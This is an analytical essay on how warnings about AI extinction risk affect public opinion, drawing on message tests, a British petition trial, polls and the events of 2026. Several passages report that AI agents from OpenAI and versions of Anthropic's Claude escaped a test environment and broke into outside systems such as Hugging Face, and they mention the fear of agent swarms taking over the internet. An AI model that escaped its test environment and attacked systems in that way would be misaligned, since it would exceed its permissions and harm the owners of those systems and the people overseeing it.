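Unfamiliarity is a more plausible reason why people rank extinction low. The paper discusses *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that raised public concern, and suggests that it worked because many viewers remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima. AI has caused no comparable disaster for people to remember or picture. But people may also rank extinction low because they think it is unlikely, as surveys cited in the paper suggest. On Witte's model, such people need better evidence of the risk, and a message with a different theme would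 not address their doubts about extinction.

The format of the test may have made this worse. One sentence is enough to convey the risk of losing a job, but not to explain why anyone would expect extinction. Longer texts seem to do better. In a pilot study by Wilson, people spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Such figures need a comparison with people who read about something else, because participants can usually guess what answer a researcher hopes for. Still, the figures suggest that the subject doesn't make most people stop paying attention.

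*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a test of stories that researchers drafted with ChatGPT in June 2023. It recommends vivid stories, particularly ones that show how the danger affects individual people. Messages about jobs and children are already about people, whereas writers often present extinction as an argument about what software might do. Part of the gap between the themes may therefore come from how people usually write about them. A fairer test would compare a story about a family that loses its income with one about a family in a world where people have lost control of AI.

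### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a preregistered trial that randomised what 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI. It measured their willingness to act and scored each harm on a mobilisation index. Environmental harms scored 100, while human extinction had the lowest score, 14.

The British and American tests used different methods and different lists of harms.

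| Harm | American best-worst test, 2025 | British mobilisation index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | Not tested | 100 |
| Job losses | Highest | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | Not a separate theme | 38 |
| Harm to children | Second highest | Not tested separately |
| Extinction | Lowest | 14 |

Extinction came last under two quite different methods, so its low rank is probably not a quirk of either. The results agree much less on what campaigners should say instead. Data centres' use of water and power did best in Britain but wasn't on the American list, while jobs, which did best in America, came well behind it in Britain. A campaigner who had read only one of the studies would therefore choose a different lead message depending on which one it was.

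A harm that worries people may not mobilise them. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern in Social Change Lab's research, and concludes that warfare is the most likely to prompt protest. If this finding comes from the same trial, the conclusion doesn't follow, because environmental harms ranked first on the index of willingness to act.

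### What a score of 14 means

A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act on a warning of extinction, or that the warning made anyone less willing to act. It means the warning was 14% as effective as a warning about the environment only if zero on the index stands for no effect.

The top harm scored exactly 100, which suggests that the index measures each harm against the most mobilising one. Extinction scored lowest but above 0, so the index does not run from the least to the most mobilising harm. Either zero stands for something else, such as a control group's answers, or the index combines several measures on which extinction did not always come last.

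What zero means on the index matters a great deal for a campaign. Suppose that 30% of people who read about the environment sign a petition and that the index reflects only signatures. If zero means that nobody signs, a score of 14 means that 4.2% of people who read about extinction sign, and a campaign that switched from extinction to the environment would get about seven times as many signatures. If zero stands for the 25% who would sign without reading anything, a score of 14 means that 25.7% sign, and the same switch would get about a sixth more.

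When asked, more than a quarter of the British adults in the trial (roughly 870 people) signed a real petition for AI regulation. The total doesn't show which harm persuaded them, or how many would have signed without reading about any harm.

The middle of the ranking is probably less certain than the ends. In its funding proposal on the research-funding site Manifund, Social Change Lab planned to divide participants among eight conditions. If the British trial did so evenly, each condition had about 430 people. If a quarter of them signed, the difference between two harms would have had to be at least about 8 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Measures of willingness can detect smaller differences than a count of signatures, but scores of 58 for job losses and 38 for damaged relationships aren't enough reason for a campaign to choose the first over the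 second.

### Anger and nearness in time

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. People were also more willing to act on present harms than on later ones, and on harms to others, especially people they felt responsible for. The anger finding matches what Social Change Lab expected, since in a 2025 essay it had already described anger as a key ingredient of movements.

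Anger can predict action without causing it. Someone who already distrusts technology companies may get angry when she reads about a data centre and also sign the petition. She might have signed it even if the text had left her calm. To test whether anger is a cause, researchers have to vary how angry a message makes people while keeping its subject the same.

Another trial by the same organisation comes closer to this, although it concerned the right to protest, not AI. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, randomly assigned 3,493 British adults to read one of five kinds of message or an unrelated text. Messages about companies using the courts to shut down protests changed attitudes to the current restrictions the most, mainly by making people angry. They also made people more willing to act. But only messages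 showing that protest works led more people to click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP, even though these messages had the smallest effect on attitudes.

The increase in clicks was about 2 percentage points. If the six groups were of equal size, each had about 580 people, so the difference amounts to around a dozen clicks, and another trial might not find it. Still, Ostarek and colleagues wrote more than 30 texts for each kind of message, so one clumsy sentence could not have decided the result, a safeguard that the American test of AI messages lacks.

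Together the trials suggest that anger helps but that people also need to believe they can win. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* gives compatible advice to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI differently. Both sets of findings count against warning that AI will probably kill everyone without saying how people could prevent it.

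Although extinction lies in the future and has no culprit yet, a warning about it can focus on the present, because companies are building the technology today. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* reports. That accusation blames specific companies for something happening now. The rankings can't show whether it would work better than a forecast of extinction, because the subjects they compare differ in many ways besides nearness and blame. A researcher could test this by giving one group the forecast and another the accusation, with the same probability of disaster in both.

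### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often object that they distract people from harm AI already does. The Nation argues that speculation about out-of-control AI helps people avoid thinking about systems under their owners' control, such as the software that reportedly helped the Israeli military choose targets in Gaza.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of present harms or a benefit to society. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

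The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about the other. They are weaker evidence about politics, because a parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between biased software and extinction. The Nation's complaint is partly about how politicians and journalists spend their time, and a survey of readers can't settle that.

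In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, a few headlines about catastrophe raised concern about it, so such warnings do influence people even though other warnings are more popular in the rankings. The experiments did not address whether the extra concern leads to any action.

### Incidents and executives

The source of a warning may matter as much as its subject. In focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in the summer of 2026, a real incident involving AI persuaded conservatives who had not been convinced by warnings from AI executives.

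There are good reasons to expect this. An executive who says his product may be extremely dangerous is also saying that it is extremely powerful, which could help him sell it. He may also want rules that his smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The Nation quotes David Sacks, an investor who advises Donald Trump on AI, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A conservative who has heard this from someone on her own side can dismiss the next executive's warning without considering the evidence. An incident is harder to dismiss in this way, particularly if it embarrasses the company involved.

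Focus groups can show how people reason but not how common that reasoning is, because the groups are small and participants influence one another. An experiment could check the result by comparing how conservatives respond to the same warning when it comes from an executive, a scientist with no stake in the industry, or a plain account of an incident.

This question remains open because the rankings compare different harms but not different speakers. *Messages, frames and messengers* proposes an organisation for AI, modelled on Climate Outreach, that would turn audience research into free guidance and train trusted messengers to use it. If the focus groups are right, finding those messengers may increase the effect of a warning about extinction more than rewriting it would.

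### Whether to lead with nearby harms

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners start with harms people already care about, then use that attention to push for rules that also cover catastrophic risk. In their example, public anger about chatbots and suicide leads a government to require safety tests before companies release a model, along with independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. All of these could also help against a model that might escape its developers' control. They compare this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a single environmental agenda, but call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction.

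A law that makes companies test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would create inspectors, reporting duties and penalties, and a later government could add tests for more dangerous abilities. But banning children from using chatbots would do almost nothing about loss of control, and the paper warns that campaigns may stall at age limits or parental controls.

Environmental harms, the most mobilising in the British trial, may carry over even less. People who object to a data centre because it raises their electricity bills will be satisfied if someone else pays. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that Anthropic pledged in early 2026 to cover the extra energy costs of its data centres, and that most of the large technology companies then signed a similar pledge. If they keep it, residents will have won protection from those costs, but the companies will still be able to train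 the same models.

The choice of demand matters as well as the choice of warning, because the same grievance can support a demand that does affect catastrophic risk. In *A Strategic Opportunity On AI*, the campaign strategist Chris Rose (2026) argues that governments should respond to the extinction warnings of September 2026 with a moratorium on building data centres. Residents worried about water and people worried about extinction could both support it. A moratorium would slow AI development only if companies couldn't build elsewhere, and it wouldn't affect the data centres they already have.

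Past campaigns about particular harms from AI have tended to stay narrow. In an essay published by Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because of a facial recognition error. It credits the outcry over his arrest with forcing cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology, but San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using it in May 2019, eight months before the arrest. The essay is more reliable in its broader observation that such campaigns dealt with specific harms and did not grow into a movement about the larger risks of AI.

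Suppose a campaign about electricity bills would bring out 5,000 people and a campaign about extinction 1,000. The campaign about bills would win more support for measures against catastrophic risk only if more than a fifth of its supporters went on to back them. Nobody has measured that share. Researchers could do so in a follow-up experiment by showing people a message about a nearby harm and then asking them to sign either a petition on that harm or one for mandatory testing of the most powerful models.

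Campaigners may also be able to achieve some of their aims without broad public support. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports that more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties support a call by the campaign group ControlAI for stronger safeguards on advanced AI. Legislators regularly deal with dangers they have never experienced, and a campaigner who meets a legislator has half an hour to explain a risk instead of a sentence. So a message that ranks last in tests on the public could still be the right one for a meeting with a minister. But politicians who support a statement may not vote for a costly law when an industry opposes it and few voters care, which is when public pressure would matter most.

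The rankings may also be out of date, since the American test took place in October 2025 and the British trial reported in early 2026. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into the website of another company, Hugging Face. Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Formosa Deportiva, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. A 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before joined another group, Pull the Plug, because of both events.

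Trippenbach and colleagues' reasoning suggests that warnings about loss of control should now do better. They argued that people engage with dangers they can picture and judge how likely a danger is by how easily examples come to mind. In October 2025 most people could picture an AI system escaping human control only from films, but a year later they could recall a news story. Extinction is as unfamiliar as before, so warnings about these two existential risks may now score quite differently, although the American test put them under one theme.

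The sign-ups can't show that the ranking has changed, because a few hundred people could volunteer even if extinction still ranked last among the public. The incident, the resignation and the news coverage also came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell which of them prompted the sign-ups. Repeating the American survey with the same 18 messages would take two days of fieldwork and would show whether extinction has moved up. Adding a group that read no message, and giving everyone a real petition at the end, would show whether any of the messages persuade people to sign.

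## Emergency warnings about AI in 2026 and what followed

By December 2026, people who ran or had worked for the leading AI companies were warning of disasters that might be months or a few years away, and a US senator had called AI a national emergency. About half of Americans wanted a pause in developing more advanced AI. Yet few voters had ranked AI among their top issues earlier in the year, and Congress had not passed a pause or a ban. Campaigns against local data centres won many more votes than campaigns about the risk of extinction from AI, but people can oppose a data centre without fearing extinction.

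### From a global priority to a national emergency

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. BusinessWorld reported that the institute's director of US policy compared the moment to the beginning of the nuclear era. The companies did not pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

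In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it.

Neither text was quite an emergency claim. The letter called for immediate action, but its main argument was the precautionary one that companies should develop powerful AI only once they were confident its effects would be good. The statement described the gravest possible harm but set no deadline, so a government could have fully agreed with it and still taken ten years to respond.

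Estimates of the time left became much shorter in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three versions of its Claude model had also broken into outside systems, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic CEO warns AI race is moving faster than humanity can control* (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September. He warned that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Singh, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Joe Benton, a safety researcher who left Anthropic at about the same time, accused AI companies of underinvesting in safety.

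On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow AI development. He wrote that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and that this could outpace people's ability to control it. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him, while Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details were unfinished.

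Amodei had signed a statement about extinction three years earlier. His new warning was similarly severe, but it added dates. The remedy he proposed was mild compared with the warning. He explained that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, though accounts of how far differ. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), it delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Common Dreams (2026) describes the company as "halting development" of its most advanced models, which would be a much bigger step than either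 of the other accounts describes.

### What Sanders said on 2 December

Two days later Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency that required immediate action from Congress. He warned that AI could wipe out humanity and said most scientists believed AI smarter than people could arrive very soon. He wanted Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. According to Hindustan Times, he also listed recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and an outage lasting several days in a classified system at the National Security Agency. Common Dreams reports that he suggested such incidents could be the start of catastrophic breakdowns, though they support his case only if AI caused them.

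Sanders also made a precautionary argument. He said his critics might be right that AI would turn out safe without any action by Congress, but "I would rather be safe than sorry." This argument doesn't require a high probability of disaster or a short deadline. He needed it because some of his evidence did not support calling AI an emergency. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, who estimated a 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades. That is an appalling risk, but a danger spread over decades could leave time for ordinary legislation. The case for acting this winter depends on estimates of much shorter timelines, such as Amodei's.

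His everyday comparisons also supported ordinary regulation. If a restaurant made its customers sick, he said, the health department would shut it down. Health departments do this under permanent laws, without declaring an emergency. The comparison is a good argument for giving AI a regulator that can order shutdowns, but a weaker one for exceptional measures.

Bernie Sanders's speech had no legal effect, because only a President can activate national emergency powers. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* presents it as a call on Donald Trump to act. However, Sanders directed his demands at Congress. He did say "Mr. President", but senators use that title for whoever is presiding over the Senate. Whom he was addressing matters because Trump opposes slowing AI down. Trump has used the same emergency powers to speed up energy projects, and he might well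 use them to build AI faster.

### What Americans believed about extinction

The polling company Public First questioned 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September, while that month's warnings were still in the news. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together these make up the 63% that made headlines. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes all these answers as fear, although people can think a risk is moderate without being afraid of it.

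Other polls produced very different figures. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that only 27% of registered voters polled for the magazine The Argument in late May and early June said AI would probably cause human extinction.

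The three polls asked different questions, so their results don't show that belief in extinction more than doubled over the summer. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could honestly choose "moderate risk" in Politico's poll, tell Quinnipiac that they are somewhat concerned, and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely, all without changing their mind.

The polling company YouGov has asked a more consistent question, about how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The figure was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% in late 2024 (reported by MarketingProfs). Given the sample sizes, the fall between the last two polls was probably between 3 and 11 points.

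The April 2023 poll took place less than two weeks after the pause letter, so it may have measured a peak in concern. To check whether its wording had inflated the result, YouGov repeated the poll without asking about the pause first, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. Again, 46% were concerned, while 10% thought it impossible. In any case, the most famous warnings of 2023 did not start a lasting rise in concern. YouGov found concern rising again between March and June 2025, more than a year before Coxon resigned.

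YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023 but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Trump's support for the industry may have made liberals more suspicious of it and reassured conservatives, and their feelings about technology billionaires could have had a similar effect. The comparison covers more than three years, so it can't show how much of the change came after the warnings.

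The size of the partisan divide depends on the question. In Politico's poll, about 72% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 61% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. A week later, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Neither gap is as wide as the one on climate change, but warnings that come mainly from one side could widen the divide on AI.

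Pollsters have also repeated broader questions about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether people feel more concerned than excited, Gallup (2026) asks whether AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac University (2026) asks whether it will reduce job opportunities.

| Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 52% in 2023 | 52% in June 2026 |
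| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University) | 56% in April 2025 | 70% in March 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University) | About the same in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |

Only the last row clearly compares answers from before and after the September warnings, and it shows little change. People may reasonably think that AI has become more dangerous to humanity without expecting it to make their own daily lives worse. Expectations of job losses rose sharply before the warnings began, so some of the hostility to AI in the autumn was unrelated to the warnings.

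### Slowing down, pausing and setting standards

Asked to choose between pausing and continuing the development of more advanced AI, 48% of Americans in Politico's poll preferred to pause and 31% to continue. Among Trump voters, the figures were 44% and 40%. If the poll included about 800 Trump voters, that four-point lead could easily be due to chance.

People answer differently when a poll offers more options. Quinnipiac offered four, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Some people who chose a pause in Politico's poll probably wanted a milder option that it didn't offer.

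Ordinary regulation had much more support. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Campaigners who ask for standards therefore start with many more supporters than those who ask for a halt. Asking for standards also fits the precautionary frame, which doesn't require people to agree on how little time is left.

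Public First found similar attitudes to a pause in the other countries where it asked the question. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll, gives support ranging from 45.1% to 50.8% across the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, with only Britain above half. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, nonetheless describes this as majority support and as a panic that has spread through Western countries, although the poll has no earlier round to show a spread. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled. This is compatible with support for a pause, since someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still want its makers to pause.

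### Concern without priority

In the poll for The Argument, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. Since 27% thought extinction likely overall, only about 2% thought so and also put AI in their top two.

About 7% (2 out of 27) of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared with about 5% (4 out of 73) of everyone else. The percentages are rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or could disappear. Either way, believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have made hardly any difference to whether people treated it as a political priority.

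Some of these voters may not have meant their answer very seriously. Others may believe it but see no candidate who could do anything about it, in which case Witte's model of fear would predict that they turn to problems they can affect. Voters who are asked to rank issues must also weigh AI against their monthly bills.

Other measures of AI's importance to voters before the September warnings were just as low. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss. The cost of living came first at 15%, and AI was not among the answers that reached 4%. In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

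The warnings might have changed this, but there is little later evidence. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that voters' top priorities in late October were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. AI could still have risen well above 6% without reaching the top three.

In early October, half of Americans were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, according to Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026). More were very concerned about petrol and energy prices (74%) and the price of food and consumer goods (73%).

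### Volunteers and data centre votes

Alarm brought some people into AI safety groups. PauseAI gained 681 volunteers in the week of Coxon's warning. Public demonstrations seem to have stayed small, at least in New York. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group with signs outside City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

Sanders said in his speech that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to limit data centre construction or impose a moratorium on it. The ratio exaggerates how widespread the opposition is, because communities where many people object are more likely to hold a vote. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres also played a prominent part in major races before the midterm elections.

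A volunteer may give up every weekend, while voting on a ballot question takes a few minutes, so 681 volunteers might matter more to a campaign than several thousand sympathetic voters. But a local campaign has advantages that a campaign against extinction lacks. Residents know which body can refuse the building, when it will decide and how many votes they need. If they win, the building does not go up. Someone who wants to prevent extinction has to influence several companies and at least two governments, and may never find out whether they succeeded.

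The two campaigns also have different supporters. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes opposition to data centres and fear of extinction as separate ways of opposing the same thing. An Associated Press poll cited by Common Dreams supports this, since about 60% of respondents backed limits on new data centres, and many worried about local water supplies and electricity prices.

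Sanders tries to unite local opposition to data centres with concern about extinction from AI. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced legislation for a national moratorium on building data centres. In *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters’ views on AI, robotics technology*, he describes the moratorium as a way to gain time to write guidelines. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump and an unlikely ally, appeared with him at a forum on AI in Washington in September. In his December speech, Sanders cited the local votes and the danger of extinction as reasons for Congress to act. Legislators persuaded by the local votes may offer him only limits on data centres.

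### Pledges, bills and adopted rules

Politicians and companies responded to the warnings with a great many announcements, but these had very different standing in early December 2026.

| Measure | Standing |
|---|---|
| Local limits on data centres | Voters approved them in 46 communities, according to Sanders |
| A delay of at least six weeks in pretraining | Anthropic announced it for its own next model |
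| Outside evaluators with access like that of employees | Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI |
| A speed limit on AI that improves itself | Amodei proposed it |
| A ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI | Sanders introduced a bill, which Congress had not passed |
| A national moratorium on new data centres | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill, which Congress had not passed |
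| Stronger British safeguards on advanced AI | More than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's call for them |

Only the first row lists decisions by voters. A company can withdraw a pledge whenever it likes, and other companies may not match it. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, acknowledged the second problem on 30 November when they called for shared standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. They also wanted "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", Phillips reports, but neither of them can adopt such a rule for the industry. Even if the companies wanted to coordinate, it is unclear whether competition authorities would let them, according to The Business Times.

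Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported it on 3 September, before the sponsors released the full text. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when a new Congress begins and unfinished bills lapse. Other members of Congress have proposed regulating advanced AI without banning it, and none of those bills had become law either.

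ControlAI has tried to persuade legislators directly instead of waiting for voters to prioritise AI. The support it has won in Britain gives ministers some evidence that legislators would vote for a bill, although supporters have backed a general call rather than particular safeguards.

Government leaders were divided. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, joined the calls for caution and invited the leading companies to discuss how the European Union could help. Digi24 points out that the warnings were awkward for European officials, who had spent most of the previous year trying to catch up in AI. Trump took the opposite position. According to Hindustan Times, he said in August that communities rejecting data centres could become "backwards and poor", and in November he threatened to penalise American companies that built data centres abroad.

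### Why nobody can isolate the effect of the alarm

The dates alone rule out some causal claims. Sanders's speech came after the September polls, the volunteers, the local votes he cited and Anthropic's delay, so it can't have caused any of them. Coxon's resignation can't have prompted the Sanders bill, which Axios had reported six days earlier. Sanders had already pointed to the Hugging Face attack when he announced the bill.

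The rest of what followed had several possible causes that occurred close together. Within five months, the public heard about AI agents breaking into companies, a researcher quitting his job, and executives asking for limits on their own industry. Candidates were also campaigning on data centres, and AI was improving quickly. Each of these might have worried people even without alarming language.

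The incidents also partly caused the warnings. Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons for writing. The same events could have produced both the warnings and the public's response, as when an outbreak worsens before WHO declares an emergency.

A survey already in progress when news breaks can provide limited evidence of the news's effect. If a pollster interviews 500 people the day before a speech and 500 the day after, and the two groups are otherwise similar, a jump in their answers probably comes from that day's news. This would work better for Coxon's resignation than for Sanders's speech, which came only two days after Amodei's second essay. It would still measure the effect of the whole event, without separating out what the word "emergency" added.

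### The argument that time is short

People who want exceptional action on AI usually rely on several claims together:

1. AI much more capable than people could escape their control and kill everyone.
2. Companies may build it within a few years, or sooner.
3. Ordinary legislation would take longer than that.
4. Companies can't solve the problem alone, because whoever slows down loses ground to rivals.
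5. A pause or ban would reduce the danger.

Some serious people support the first claim. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that Sanders quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as earnestly believing that AI could kill all humans. The July incidents support part of the claim. They fell far short of killing everyone, but they showed that agents could break out of a test and attack systems that nobody had told them to attack.

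The second and third claims have to be read together. In the formula that Lenton and his colleagues used for the climate, urgency is the reaction time divided by the time left. Suppose Congress needs 24 months to pass a law and set up inspections. If dangerous AI is 60 months away, urgency is 0.4 and ordinary legislation is fast enough. If it is 12 months away, urgency is 2 and the inspections will start a year too late. Two people who agree about how bad the danger is can therefore disagree about whether it is an emergency, because they expect it at different times.

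By the same calculation, a short delay achieves little by itself. If every company copied Anthropic and this delayed the danger by six weeks, the time left would rise from 12 months to about 13.4 and urgency would fall from 2 to 1.8. The delay would be more valuable if legislators used it to pass a law.

Legislatures can also move faster than usual in an emergency. Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week in March 2020. This supports using the emergency frame to speed up legislation, since MPs would probably not have hurried if they had thought the problem could wait. But the virus was already filling hospitals in Italy, and MPs could look back at earlier pandemics. Legislators hurrying to regulate superintelligence would have nothing comparable to guide them, and might write a bad law.

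Events in the autumn were consistent with the fourth claim. Das (2026), in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*, reports that Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, doubted that AI companies would stop developing models. His reasons were business pressure and the concern that China might go ahead if the United States stopped. Whitfield Diffie, a cryptographer, thought people who believed they could control the speed of development were "just deluding themselves".

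Their doubts weaken the fifth claim as much as they support the fourth. If competition is so strong that no company can stop, a ban in one country may only change which company gets there first. Supporters of a pause need an agreement that covers China and a way to check that everyone keeps it. Amodei accounts for this in his plan, which starts with outside evaluators and moves to coordination among democracies and then worldwide, but a company can take only the first of these steps by itself.

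"Better safe than sorry" doesn't settle whether to slow AI development, because it can also support Trump's argument that slowing down would give China an advantage. If a Chinese lead in AI would also be grave and hard to reverse, precaution is a reason to avoid that too. People still have to compare the two dangers, which the slogan was meant to make unnecessary.

### Preparing institutions instead

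Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will largely determine how fast it affects the world. A new model may exist within months, while hospitals, courts and companies take years to change how they work. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence will follow. They conclude that governments should reform institutions and make society better able to withstand harm and recover from it.

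Their argument is strong for effects that depend on adoption. An employer cannot replace its accountants with AI until it has reorganised its accounts, which gives a government some time to help the accountants. The argument is weaker for attacks. Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to break in. If Amodei is right about botnets, slow-moving organisations would be easier targets, because they also take longer to repair their software.

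Yet resilience would help against attacks too, so even someone who expects disaster soon has reason to want it. Better security reduces the damage from a swarm of agents, and a regulator with trained staff can react in weeks instead of years. By the formula, both make the situation less of an emergency. The conflict is over what to do before those preparations are finished. Supporters of a pause would stop building more powerful AI, while people who expect slow effects can accept that companies carry on.

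Another objection to the word "emergency" is political. Emergency powers belong to whoever holds office, and the US President wants more AI. Campaigners who persuade the public that AI justifies exceptional measures can't choose which measures he takes. They can avoid part of this problem by asking Congress for specific limits, as Sanders did.

### Marketing, hoaxes and moral panic

Some critics think the alarm is false. Trump has alleged a conspiracy behind the talk of AI getting out of control, according to a Turkish report in Cumhuriyet, *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. In Politico's poll, 26% of Americans said executives' warnings were marketing, while about half thought the executives sincerely believed them.

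Suspicion is reasonable when the speaker has something to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, so their executives had an unusually strong interest in looking powerful and responsible. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, and this motive doesn't explain all the warnings, since Coxon gave up his job to deliver his and Hinton has no model to sell.

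Calling the alarm a moral panic is a more careful criticism because it allows that everyone may be sincere. A moral panic is a wave of public fear out of proportion to the danger, so a critic needs an estimate of the danger as well as evidence of the fear, and people disagree about that estimate. "Panic" is also a better description of a few weeks of news coverage than of voters. In June polling, most people who expected extinction did not rank AI among their top two issues.

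Sanders said that critics who call him an alarmist were asking the public to trust in the decency of the billionaires who own the companies. This is a good reply to anyone who wants no regulation, but it doesn't answer Kapoor and his colleagues, who want institutions to do more.

### Racing and violence

A warning that AI will soon be overwhelmingly powerful could encourage people to build it faster. A government that hears the warning may worry more about an enemy building such AI first than about losing control of it. IRTAFAX reports that almost half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not fall behind in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks. In several of the six countries, though, most people would accept falling behind for the sake of safety, according to Digi24.

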